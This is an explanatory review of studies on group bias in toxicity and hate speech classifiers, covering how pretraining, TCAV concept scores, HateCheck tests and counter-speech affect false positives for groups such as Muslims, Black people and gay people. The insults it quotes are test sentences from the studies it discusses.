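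Other choices made after pretraining affected bias in Baldini and colleagues' tests. On the news comments, more fine-tuning data kept reducing bias after accuracy had levelled off. Adjusting BERT's output scores without retraining cut the gap for comments mentioning religion from 0.18 to 0.08, but left the gap for LGBT people at 0.15. The number of weights in a model was only weakly related to its bias.

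The problem persists in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech recognition system that differ only in random seed. For Black speakers, the group the system served worst, results varied 2.7 times as much between runs as expected from a single run's margin of error.

### Changing what the model reads

A researcher can give a finished encoder different text to learn from instead of damaging it. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued RoBERTa's pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, after filtering out hateful content. They then fine-tuned each version on the same hate speech data. The left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score on a political questionnaire from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

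The versions detected hate speech about equally well overall, but they differed in how well they detected hate against particular groups. Because only the pretraining text varied, these differences probably came from that text, although with a single run of each version they could also be due to chance. This is a better test of pretraining than adding noise, since every version remained a competent classifier. However, Feng and colleagues measured political leaning, so we can't tell from their experiment whether negative associations with a group were responsible.

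Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved to generative models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the fine-tuned models, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

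That looks like the opposite of what Steed and colleagues found, but the tasks are very different. General instructions don't cover how to label comments about Muslims, whereas 130,000 labelled comments are direct evidence of which words are associated with toxicity. Most of the 32 biases are also unrelated to social groups.

Two other studies from 2025 tried to remove stereotypes from generative models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, found that changes to a model's weights that reduced stereotypes also worked on fine-tuned versions, and inferred that bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) studies decisions based on tables of data. It describes the earlier evidence on pretrained language models as mixed, with weak or negligible correlations in some studies of fine-tuning.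 *Bias after Prompting* (2025) concludes that earlier work had not shown significant bias transfer for fine-tuning in general, and contrasts this with prompting.

The most useful recent development for encoders is a way to run the experiment with less computation. Trhlik and colleagues used small BERT-like models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. Pretraining one takes just over 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT. When they applied several debiasing methods to both, the changes in bias and performance in the small models had a correlation of 0.98 with those in BERT.

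They then altered the pretraining text itself, adding a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. The resulting encoder was clearly less biased than the standard one and performed nearly as well. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the balance mattered more than the extra text. They scored bias using pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and did not measure the false positives of a toxicity classifier built on either encoder. At this cost, a researcher could measure those false positives with several seeds for each version, and alter how the text portrays gay people or Muslims as well as women.

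## How a toxicity classifier uses sentiment when a group is named

Steed and colleagues could not determine why a pretrained classifier flags the word "gay" even when its training comments never contain it. The encoder may link the word to negative sentiment, which the classifier then treats as a sign of toxicity. If that were the whole explanation, positive words about the group should offset the effect. But in *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada found that even strongly positive words about Black people, Muslims and gay people push a fine-tuned toxicity classifier towards a toxic label. They did not measure the encoder's associations before fine-tuning, so their results do not show where the classifier learned this response.

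### Fair outcomes and fair processes

Gaps in false positive rates measure outcome fairness, which is whether a system's results are equally good for every group. Process fairness, also called procedural fairness, concerns how the system reaches those results, including which facts it should use at all. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) examines COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The COMPAS questionnaire covers school grades and whether the defendant's mother was ever arrested. People might object that grades are irrelevant, or that nobody chooses their mother's criminal record.

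Nejadgholi and colleagues focus on how much weight a system gives each fact. They cite the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which the plaintiffs argued that the university gave Asian American applicants less credit for their achievements than it gave white applicants. By analogy, they consider a classifier unfair if it ignores a feature for some groups or relies on it too heavily for others.

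An unfair process does not always produce unfair outcomes. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that favoured one group, but required the models to give both groups favourable decisions equally often. The process the models used to make decisions came to favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the bias in the data. Evidence that a classifier treats sentiment differently for Muslims and for women therefore does not by itself show that it makes more mistakes about Muslims.

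### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

The Canadian team used Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which checks whether a label's score rises when a text's internal vector moves slightly in the direction of a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it for image classifiers. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, they train a simple linear classifier to separate the network's vectors for striped pictures from its vectors for random pictures. The direction for stripes is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points to the striped side.

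Nejadgholi and colleagues find the direction more simply. They run N short sentences that express the idea through the classifier's encoder and average the resulting vectors r:

v = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) ÷ N

They then take a set of unrelated texts. For each text x they compute the gradient ∇h(x), a list of how much the label's score h would change with a small increase in each number of the text's vector. (The score here is the raw value before the classifier converts it to a probability.) The text's sensitivity to the idea is

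S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The TCAV score is the share of texts with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = number of texts with S(x) > 0 ÷ number of texts

For example, suppose the vectors for three sentences with negative words are (3, 1), (2, 0) and (4, 2). Then v is (3, 1).

| Text | Gradient of the toxicity score | S(x) for v = (3, 1) | S(x) for v = (0, 1) |
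|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.4 | −0.5 |

With v = (3, 1), three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The size of a positive sensitivity doesn't affect the score, so 0.001 would count as much as 0.5.

In the last column, the direction comes from a comparison with random sentences. If those sentences average (3, 0), subtracting that average from (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the score falls to 0.50. Kim and colleagues' method makes this kind of comparison by training a classifier to distinguish the concept's examples from random ones. A direction found by averaging alone also contains whatever the averaged sentences share with ordinary text.

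The team had a practical reason for leaving out the comparison. In an earlier study of anti-Asian abuse during the Covid-19 pandemic, *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) had tried training a linear classifier, but the choice of random texts affected the scores so much that they could not reproduce their results. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Concept Activation Vectors* that someone can manipulate TCAV scores by choosing the comparison examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance of a trained direction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The TCAV score can still vary if many texts have a sensitivity near zero, because a tiny change in the direction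 then reverses their signs.

Averaging also changes the meaning of a low score. In the original method, 0.5 is neutral and a score near 0 means that the idea counts against the label. In the Canadian study, directions built from random tweets score 0. Under the formula, this means that moving towards an average tweet never raises the toxicity score, and probably lowers it, since most tweets are harmless. Nejadgholi and colleagues instead interpret the 0 as no sensitivity.

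There is some evidence that TCAV scores reflect what a classifier has learned. Kim and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. In the study of anti-Asian abuse, a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had a TCAV score of 0.96 for openly abusive sentences and 0.00 for one set of indirectly abusive ones. In pairs of one abusive and one harmless tweet, it ranked the abusive tweet higher 74% of the time in a collection where the abuse was mostly open, and 64% of the time in one where it was mostly indirect.

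### Negative words without a group

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier from the Detoxify library, which also supplied the Toxic-BERT models in the disability audits. Its developer fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million comments from news websites. She also trained it to predict which groups a comment mentions, and used a training objective that rewards accuracy on comments about those groups. The researchers chose it partly because this training had reduced its outcome bias. The classifier gives each text a toxicity score and separate scores for categories including insults, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit content.

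To represent sentiment, the team used a lexicon in which people had rated 20,000 English words. They selected 100 common adjectives for each of five levels, from very negative to very positive, and put them into the sentence "They are ___." For each level they built 100 directions, each from 50 randomly chosen sentences, and tested every direction on 1,000 random tweets. Any two directions for the same level share about half their sentences, so the scores vary less than they would with new words each time.

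They also added the sentences to random tweets and measured the average change in the probability of each label. This tests more directly what happens when someone writes such a sentence.

| Added sentences | TCAV, toxicity | Change in probability of toxicity | TCAV, insult | Change in probability of insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | +0.22 | 0.92 | +0.17 |
| Negative | 0.47 | +0.12 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
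| Neutral | 0 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Profane | 0.88 | +0.27 | 0.89 | +0.16 |
| Random tweets | 0 | +0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier responds to sentiment as a toxicity filter should. It gives "I saw these people" a toxicity probability of 0.01, which rises to 0.56 with "They are terrible" and stays at 0.01 with "They are wonderful". The scores for the other labels barely change with sentiment, which makes sense because obscenities and threats depend on other kinds of words.

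A concept can also raise the predicted probability of toxicity but have a low TCAV score. The researchers mixed the very negative sentences with the very positive ones and treated the mixture as a single concept. Adding these sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11, compared with 0.12 for negative sentences, but the TCAV score was 0.01, compared with 0.47. The results for insults were similar. The mixture raised the probability by 0.09 and had a TCAV score of 0.09, while negative sentences raised it by 0.10 and had a score of 0.77.

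Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that TCAV identifies coherent concepts, whereas a change in probability can come from an incoherent mixture. In the mixture, half of the sentences raise the probability by 0.22 and half lower it by 0.01, which averages to an increase of about 0.11. TCAV averages the vectors before measuring, so the positive and negative words largely cancel out.

TCAV is useful for testing whether a classifier has learned a particular idea, but there can be many harmful cases even when the score is near zero. Half of the mixed sentences sharply raised the probability of toxicity. If a classifier rated some positive sentences about a group as toxic but not others, the TCAV score might not reveal it.

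### The same words about named groups

The team then replaced "They" with seven groups from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors, and with two neutral subjects for comparison. The table gives the TCAV scores for toxicity.

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
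| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even very positive sentences that mention Black people or gay people push more than nine texts in ten towards a toxic label. The effect is stronger for the identity attack label, where very positive sentences score 0.99 for both groups and 0.97 for Muslims. Neutral sentences score at least 0.92 on that label for every group, including women, except disabled people.

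The full results do not support the paper's claim that "Black people are wonderful" also makes an insult label more likely. The insult score for very positive words is zero for every group. For positive words, only the score for Black people is above zero, at 0.14.

The classifier has the opposite problem with disabled people. Very negative sentences about them score 0.41 for toxicity, less than half the score for "these people", and what a sentence says about them doesn't affect the identity attack label. A filter with this pattern could miss abuse of disabled people. The Google study found that Perspective flagged mentions of disability too readily, but the study tested specific descriptions such as "a deaf person", not the general phrase "disabled people".

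In their earlier study, Nejadgholi and colleagues noted that a TCAV score can be zero because the training data lacked the concept. That may be the explanation here. The groups mentioned most often in the training comments include women, Muslims, Black people, gay people and people with mental illness, but not disabled people in general. Positive words fail to lower the toxicity score for three groups, all of which are on that list. This fits a bias learned from abusive comments about those groups, but trans people and immigrants also get high toxicity scores with neutral words, and they are not on the list.

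Some labels respond mainly to one group. The threat label scores 0.33 for very negative words about Muslims, 0.32 for negative words and 0.20 even for neutral ones. The only other credible threat scores are for Black people, and they are at most 0.04. The appendix also lists threat scores of 0.70 and 0.13 for disabled people, but these are presumably a copying error, since they repeat the insult scores from a nearby row and the paper's text says that only Muslims trigger the threat label. For gay people, the label for sexually explicit content scores between 0.73 and 0.88 at every level of sentiment.

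### The group's name and the sentiment in one direction

These scores combine the influence of the group's name with that of the adjective, because each direction averages whole sentences. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. A direction named after one concept can also represent another, and the score then reflects both. In their example of a skin cancer classifier, entangled concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret.

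Nejadgholi and colleagues attribute the high scores for positive words to the group names, which seems right. But their scores don't show that the classifier uses sentiment differently for different groups, because scores could differ between groups even if sentiment had the same effect for all of them. For example, naming Muslims might add 3 to the sensitivity and naming women might add 1, while a very negative word adds 2 and a very positive word subtracts 2, whoever the sentence is about.

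| Subject | With a very negative word | With a very positive word |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Women | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The adjective makes the same difference of 4 for both groups. TCAV records only the signs, so it would give a score of 1 for both kinds of sentence about Muslims, and scores of 1 and 0 for women. The classifier would appear to ignore sentiment in sentences about Muslims, even though the groups differ only in that the values for Muslims start higher.

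Kim and colleagues' relative version of TCAV could separate the influence of sentiment from that of the group's name. It trains a direction to distinguish between two related concepts, such as brown and black hair. A direction trained to distinguish positive from negative sentences about Muslims would leave out most of what the name contributes, and researchers could compare it with one trained on positive and negative sentences about women.

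An unfair response to the name alone would still matter, but its size is unknown because the researchers report changes in probability only for the sentences beginning "They are". A TCAV score of 0.92 for very positive sentences about Black people could mean toxicity probabilities rise from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.01 to 0.40. The researchers also don't give false positive rates for each group, so the study doesn't show whether the groups with high scores are the ones whose harmless comments the classifier wrongly flags.

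The team tested only one classifier and one sentence form, and they acknowledge that other ways of expressing sentiment might give different results. They also warn that a normal pattern of scores would not prove that a classifier is fair. TCAV can find only problems that someone thinks to test for, unlike sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal vectors into features for people to interpret afterwards.

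Researchers still use the method to look for bias, sometimes with an added safeguard. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which studies systems that score spoken English, treats an irrelevant characteristic as a potential source of bias only if a linear classifier can detect it in the system's internal vectors and its direction aligns with higher or lower scores. The averaging method has no equivalent of the detection test.

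### Whether a negative description is enough

The Canadian team later asked whether classifiers label any text that contains a negative description of a group as abusive, regardless of context. "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting", for example, contains such a description but argues against it. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) compared three RoBERTa classifiers: "Civil", from the 2022 study; "Jigsaw", trained on both Wikipedia and news comments; and "TweetEval", trained on about 12,000 tweets labelled for offensiveness.

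The test used 140 hateful sentences from HateCheck, such as "Muslims are disgusting", and 140 that denounce hate. The researchers calculated each classifier's accuracy at every possible threshold from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average from 1. They call the result false sufficiency. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, it simplifies to

false sufficiency = ½ − ½ × (average probability for hateful sentences − average probability for harmless sentences)

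A classifier that averages 0.9 on hateful sentences and 0.7 on harmless ones therefore gets a false sufficiency of 0.40. Perfect separation, with probabilities of 1 and 0, gives 0, and equal averages give 0.50. The measure can be too harsh, because a classifier could rank every hateful sentence above every harmless one and still get almost 0.50 if all its probabilities were close to 1. In that case, a higher threshold would separate the hateful sentences from the harmless ones.

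The results were 0.40 for Jigsaw, 0.41 for Civil and 0.50 for TweetEval. On average, TweetEval rated sentences denouncing hate just as offensive as hateful ones, and the other two did only slightly better. People who describe or oppose prejudice against their own group are among those most likely to write sentences that denounce hate.

The researchers then checked whether TCAV could identify the worst classifier without a specially written test set. This time they trained a linear classifier to find each direction, and they added a measure of magnitude:

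magnitude = sum of all positive S(x) ÷ number of texts

In the earlier example, the positive sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the magnitude is 1.4 ÷ 4, or 0.35. The team ran another comparison for four emotions, using sentences about groups such as doctors and football players. The table shows false sufficiency before the slash and magnitude after it.

| Negative description | Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
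|---|---|---|---|
| Protected groups, disgust and anger | 0.41 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.04 | 0.50 / 0.15 |
| Other groups, disgust | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.20 |
| Other groups, anger | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
| Other groups, sadness | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.11 |
| Other groups, fear | 0.25 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

The two approaches agree less than Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude. Both rank TweetEval worst, but for all four emotions they disagree about the order of the other two classifiers. Jigsaw has lower false sufficiency than Civil but a higher magnitude. For anger, Civil does almost as badly as TweetEval on the test sentences, but its magnitude is less than an eighth as large. Magnitudes also depend on the scale of a classifier's raw scores, which can differ for reasons unrelated to bias. With only three classifiers, one clearly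 worse than the others, the results are weak evidence that TCAV can rank classifiers by their mistakes.

The follow-up also shows that the score depends heavily on how the direction is constructed. In 2022, Civil scored at least 0.97 for very negative words about six of the seven groups. In 2023, its ordinary TCAV score for negative descriptions of the same seven groups was 0.67, not significantly different from the 0.50 for random concepts. The word lists differed, but both were strongly unfavourable, so the switch from averaging to a trained linear classifier probably explains much of the change.

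### From internal measures to errors

A larger study of hate speech detectors, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), tested whether methods that estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction can detect bias in BERT, RoBERTa and three generative models. The best methods were good at finding individual biased predictions. The more weight they assigned to a group's name, the more the prediction changed when the researchers substituted another group. Some of this agreement is expected, because one of the best methods works by removing the name and measuring the change. The same methods were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, a weakness similar to the one in the TCAV comparison.

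Changing a classifier's internal variables gives stronger evidence of what it relies on than measuring them does. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) point out that a direction found by TCAV may have no role in the prediction. They built a toxicity classifier on ModernBERT, a newer encoder, in which every prediction passes through a set of learned variables. For comments correctly labelled toxic, switching off the variables that most supported the label lowered its probability by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.003 for the same number of variables chosen at random.

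They then trained a small set of multipliers for these variables to make the classifier less sensitive to group names, and left the encoder unchanged. With the multipliers, swapping one group's name for another changed the raw toxicity score by an average of 0.24, down from 0.45. The classifier also made fewer errors on harmless text. The probability that a harmless comment naming a group scores below a toxic comment naming no group rose from 0.90 to 0.93. This probability is one of the measures Borkan and colleagues proposed.

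The change also made the classifier worse at recognising abuse of the same groups. The probability that a toxic comment naming a group scores above a harmless comment that names none fell from 0.97 to 0.95, and the F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.70. Ranjbar and colleagues trained the multipliers to reduce false positives as well as sensitivity to names, so the experiment can't show whether reducing sensitivity alone would have reduced the errors. They also let the classifier learn its own variables and didn't require any of them to represent negative sentiment.

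## Text about discrimination mistaken for hate

The sentence "Statements like 'Muslims are scum' are deeply hurtful" repeats an insult to condemn it, which researchers call counter-speech. The Canadian team's follow-up study found that three RoBERTa classifiers had trouble distinguishing such sentences from hateful ones. Detectors may also mislabel text as hateful when it expresses anger about discrimination or simply contains the word "racism".

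### Sentences that condemn hate

The example comes from a template in *HateCheck*, which supplied that study's test sentences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose what *HateCheck* would test partly by interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. One described how "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and the system would then flag the post. *HateCheck* has 3,728 short sentences in 29 sets, and each set tests one ability. The harmless sentences closely resemble hateful ones, so a detector that reacts only to particular words will misclassify one or the other.

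The team tested two BERT classifiers, which they had fine-tuned on different collections of labelled tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the share of sentences each detector flagged as hateful.

| Sentences | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful (all kinds) | 76% | 66% | 90% | 9% |
| Neutral: "I live with two Muslims" | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
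| Positive: "I love immigrants" | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Negated hate: "No Muslim deserves to die" | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Condemning hate and quoting it | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Condemning hate without quoting it | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |

Three of the four detectors flagged most of the counter-speech (text condemning hate), but apparently for different reasons. The first BERT classifier flagged neutral mentions of a group even more often, so the group's name alone could explain its mistakes. Perspective flagged few neutral mentions, so it must have reacted to the insulting words as well. SiftNinja was twice as likely to flag counter-speech as hate. Some of the counter-speech probably repeats slurs, and SiftNinja flagged hate containing slurs far more often than most other kinds of hate.

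HateCheck's sentences were written to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how common this mistake is in practice. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on replies that experts had written to hateful statements. Perspective's identity-attack score, which Röttger and colleagues also used, flagged 21% of these replies. The rate may be lower than on HateCheck because many replies repeat only a few words of the original statement.

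GPT-4 flagged 9% of the replies. It flagged 29% of those with quotation marks and 7% of the others, but that is only two of seven replies and six of 83. Gligorić and colleagues then explained to GPT-4 the difference between using hateful words and mentioning them, gave it examples, and asked it to reason step by step. Its false positive rate fell to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 could evidently make the distinction but did not do so reliably without these instructions.

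### The group named and the emotion expressed

HateCheck also makes it possible to measure the effect of a group's name on its own. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, took 333 templates that exist for all seven groups and scored the resulting 2,331 sentences with five detectors. HateBERT is a version of BERT with further pretraining on posts from banned Reddit communities. ToxDect-roberta is a RoBERTa classifier whose developers tried to reduce its bias. The others were Perspective and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a generative model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe content. For each sentence, the researchers calculated

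shift = score for the sentence − median score for the seven versions of its template

If a template scores 0.8 with "Black people" and the median of its seven versions is 0.6, the shift is 0.2. The average shift was positive for gay people, Black people and Muslims in all five detectors, and negative for women and disabled people. The largest average shift was an increase of 33.9 percentage points for Black people in ToxDect-roberta, despite its developers' efforts. The larger Llama Guard model was less biased than the smaller one. Gay people, Black people and Muslims also stood out in the Canadian study of sentiment, which used TCAV.

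The shift compares groups with each other, so it doesn't show how much naming a group raises the score compared with naming none. It also averages over hateful and harmless templates, although a higher score is a mistake only on the harmless ones. To see the errors more clearly, Jin and colleagues used GPT-HateCheck, which has about 4,600 sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to cover most of the same abilities in more natural language than the templates. The figure before the slash is the share of hateful sentences that the detector caught, and the figure after it is the share of its flags that were correct.

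| Group | ToxDect-roberta | Perspective | Llama Guard 3, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25% / 71% | 62% / 98% | 83% / 100% |
| Trans people | 35% / 87% | 85% / 99% | 95% / 100% |
| Gay people | 81% / 83% | 95% / 90% | 99% / 99% |
| Black people | 96% / 70% | 97% / 84% | 98% / 88% |
| Disabled people | 23% / 82% | 55% / 98% | 93% / 99% |
| Muslims | 97% / 84% | 95% / 96% | 99% / 100% |
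| Immigrants | 36% / 95% | 58% / 99% | 79% / 100% |

ToxDect-roberta caught nearly all the hate against Black people and Muslims but missed about three quarters of the hate against women and disabled people. In all three detectors, flags were least likely to be correct for sentences about Black people. Subtracting each group's average shift from Perspective's scores raised the share of hate Perspective caught from 62% to 78% for women and from 55% to 75% for disabled people, with little loss of precision. The same correction barely helped ToxDect-roberta or Llama Guard, because most of their scores are close to 0 or 1.

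The researchers then had GPT-4o label the main emotion in each sentence. The next table shows how often the detectors wrongly flagged harmless sentences.

| Detector | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 9% | 68% |
| ToxDect-roberta | 15% | 52% |
| Perspective | 5% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller model | 6% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3, larger model | 2% | 6% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that detectors confuse hate with negative emotion, so people who express sadness or anger about hate may have their posts removed. The data fit that explanation but don't isolate the effect of emotion. The prompt asked GPT-4o for the emotion "towards" the group named. For a sentence such as "Statements like 'transgender people are freaks' are completely unacceptable", a negative label could describe the quoted insult or the writer's anger. Sentences with negative labels may therefore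 contain more insulting words, and HateCheck suggests that those words are enough to cause many false positives.

The problem persists in newer systems, despite the larger Llama Guard model's low error rates. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems based on language models, including the larger Llama Guard 3, on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. The systems' agreement with annotators from those groups ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard assigned reclaimed and derogatory uses to largely the same categories, most often hate. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots.

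Explaining the distinction between reclaimed and derogatory uses of slurs helped less than explaining counter-speech had. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language was allowed, the average probability of a violation that it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Counter-speech contains its condemnation in the text, but the meaning of a slur can depend on who wrote the post, which none of these systems could see.

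### How UNMASK finds and removes a pattern

HateCheck tests weaknesses that people already suspect. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) introduced a method that searches for patterns a classifier may be relying on, then edits them out of real comments to see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers they had fine-tuned on CivilComments, a collection of comments from news websites.

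To start the search, GPT-4o reads batches of comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "contains a word for a religion". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment. This produced 1,695 candidates for CivilComments. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 223.

A statistical filter then keeps patterns associated with a label. It uses the odds ratio, whereas the Google study of disability used the logarithm of that ratio for single words. For example, a pattern found in 300 of 2,500 toxic comments and 150 of 2,500 harmless ones has an odds ratio of about 2.1. A pattern must have a ratio of at least 1.5 both in one part of the data and in another part set aside for checking. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best scores, which combined this ratio with measures of how common and how predictive each pattern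 is.

A classifier may not use a pattern even if the pattern is associated with the labels, so the researchers first tested whether each classifier predicted "toxic" more often for harmless comments containing the pattern than for comments without it. Both classifiers did so for all ten patterns. This test is the closest the study comes to measuring a false positive rate, but the paper doesn't give the rates.

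GPT-4o then rewrote comments to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible while preserving the label. The code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the meaning. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted rewrite, the researchers calculated

change = probability of "toxic" after the edit − probability of "toxic" before it

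They counted a pattern as used by the classifier if the average change was a statistically significant fall of more than three percentage points.

### What a fall of 48 points means

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms related to racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
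| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

The figures show how many percentage points the probability of "toxic" falls when the pattern is removed. For example, a fall of 48 points would take a comment from 0.80 to 0.32. On this measure, words about racism and sexism affect the classifiers about as much as words for race and religion do.

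The table overstates each pattern's own effect, however, because it uses joint removal, in which GPT-4o tries to remove all the patterns in a comment at once. Suppose that "You idiots see racism everywhere" scores 0.90, and a rewrite without the insult or the word "racism" scores 0.10. Both patterns are credited with a fall of 80 points, even if removing "racism" alone would have lowered the score only to 0.85. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the figures as upper limits on each pattern's own contribution. Joint removal may also explain why many of the figures are close to 48, since the patterns overlap and often occur in the same comments.

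A stricter test removes one pattern at a time and leaves the others in place. In BERT, the effect was statistically significant for nine of the ten patterns, including social issues, but not for interjections (p = 0.068). The classifier therefore seems to respond to talk of racism and sexism independently of the other patterns. But the paper doesn't report how large these effects were, so the true figure for social issues could be far below 48.

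The comments in the experiment were also unlike ordinary discussions of racism. Their predicted probability of being toxic fell by 48 percentage points on average, so it must have started at an average of at least 48%, and the classifiers must already have rated many of them as toxic. In a parallel experiment on a different task, the researchers rewrote only texts that had the label associated with the pattern. If they did the same here, people had labelled all of these comments toxic.

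A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten comments, five for each pattern, and judged that 49 had kept their original label. If a toxic comment stays toxic after the edit, a much lower score is a false negative, and the experiment would mainly show that the classifiers miss abuse when familiar words are removed. Testing how the classifiers treat harmless comments about racism would require a separate experiment, starting with comments that people had labelled harmless.

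UNMASK also does not separate unfair cues from legitimate ones. In each collection of film reviews, it found ten words or phrases strongly associated with positive or negative labels, but none of those it could test significantly changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct because sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. The same could be said of "idiot" in a toxicity filter, yet derogatory terms top the list of supposedly spurious patterns.

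### A classifier built on a larger language model

Differences between groups also appear in classifiers built on models much larger than BERT. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) used NV-Embed, a version of the seven-billion-parameter language model Mistral that turns a text into a single vector. They added a small classification network and fine-tuned the system on four datasets, including 18,666 tweets from accounts of US extremist groups. They then tested it with the same insult about different groups.

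| Sentence | Probability of hate |
|---|---|
| Jews are stupid | 0.69 |
| Muslims are stupid | 0.68 |
| Black people are stupid | 0.65 |
| Gay are stupid | 0.55 |
| White people are stupid | 0.53 |
| They are stupid | 0.41 |

This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. All five sentences about a named group are insults, and all would count as hate at a threshold of 0.5. "They" might refer to anyone, so a lower score is reasonable. The sentence about gay people is also ungrammatical, which could have affected its score.

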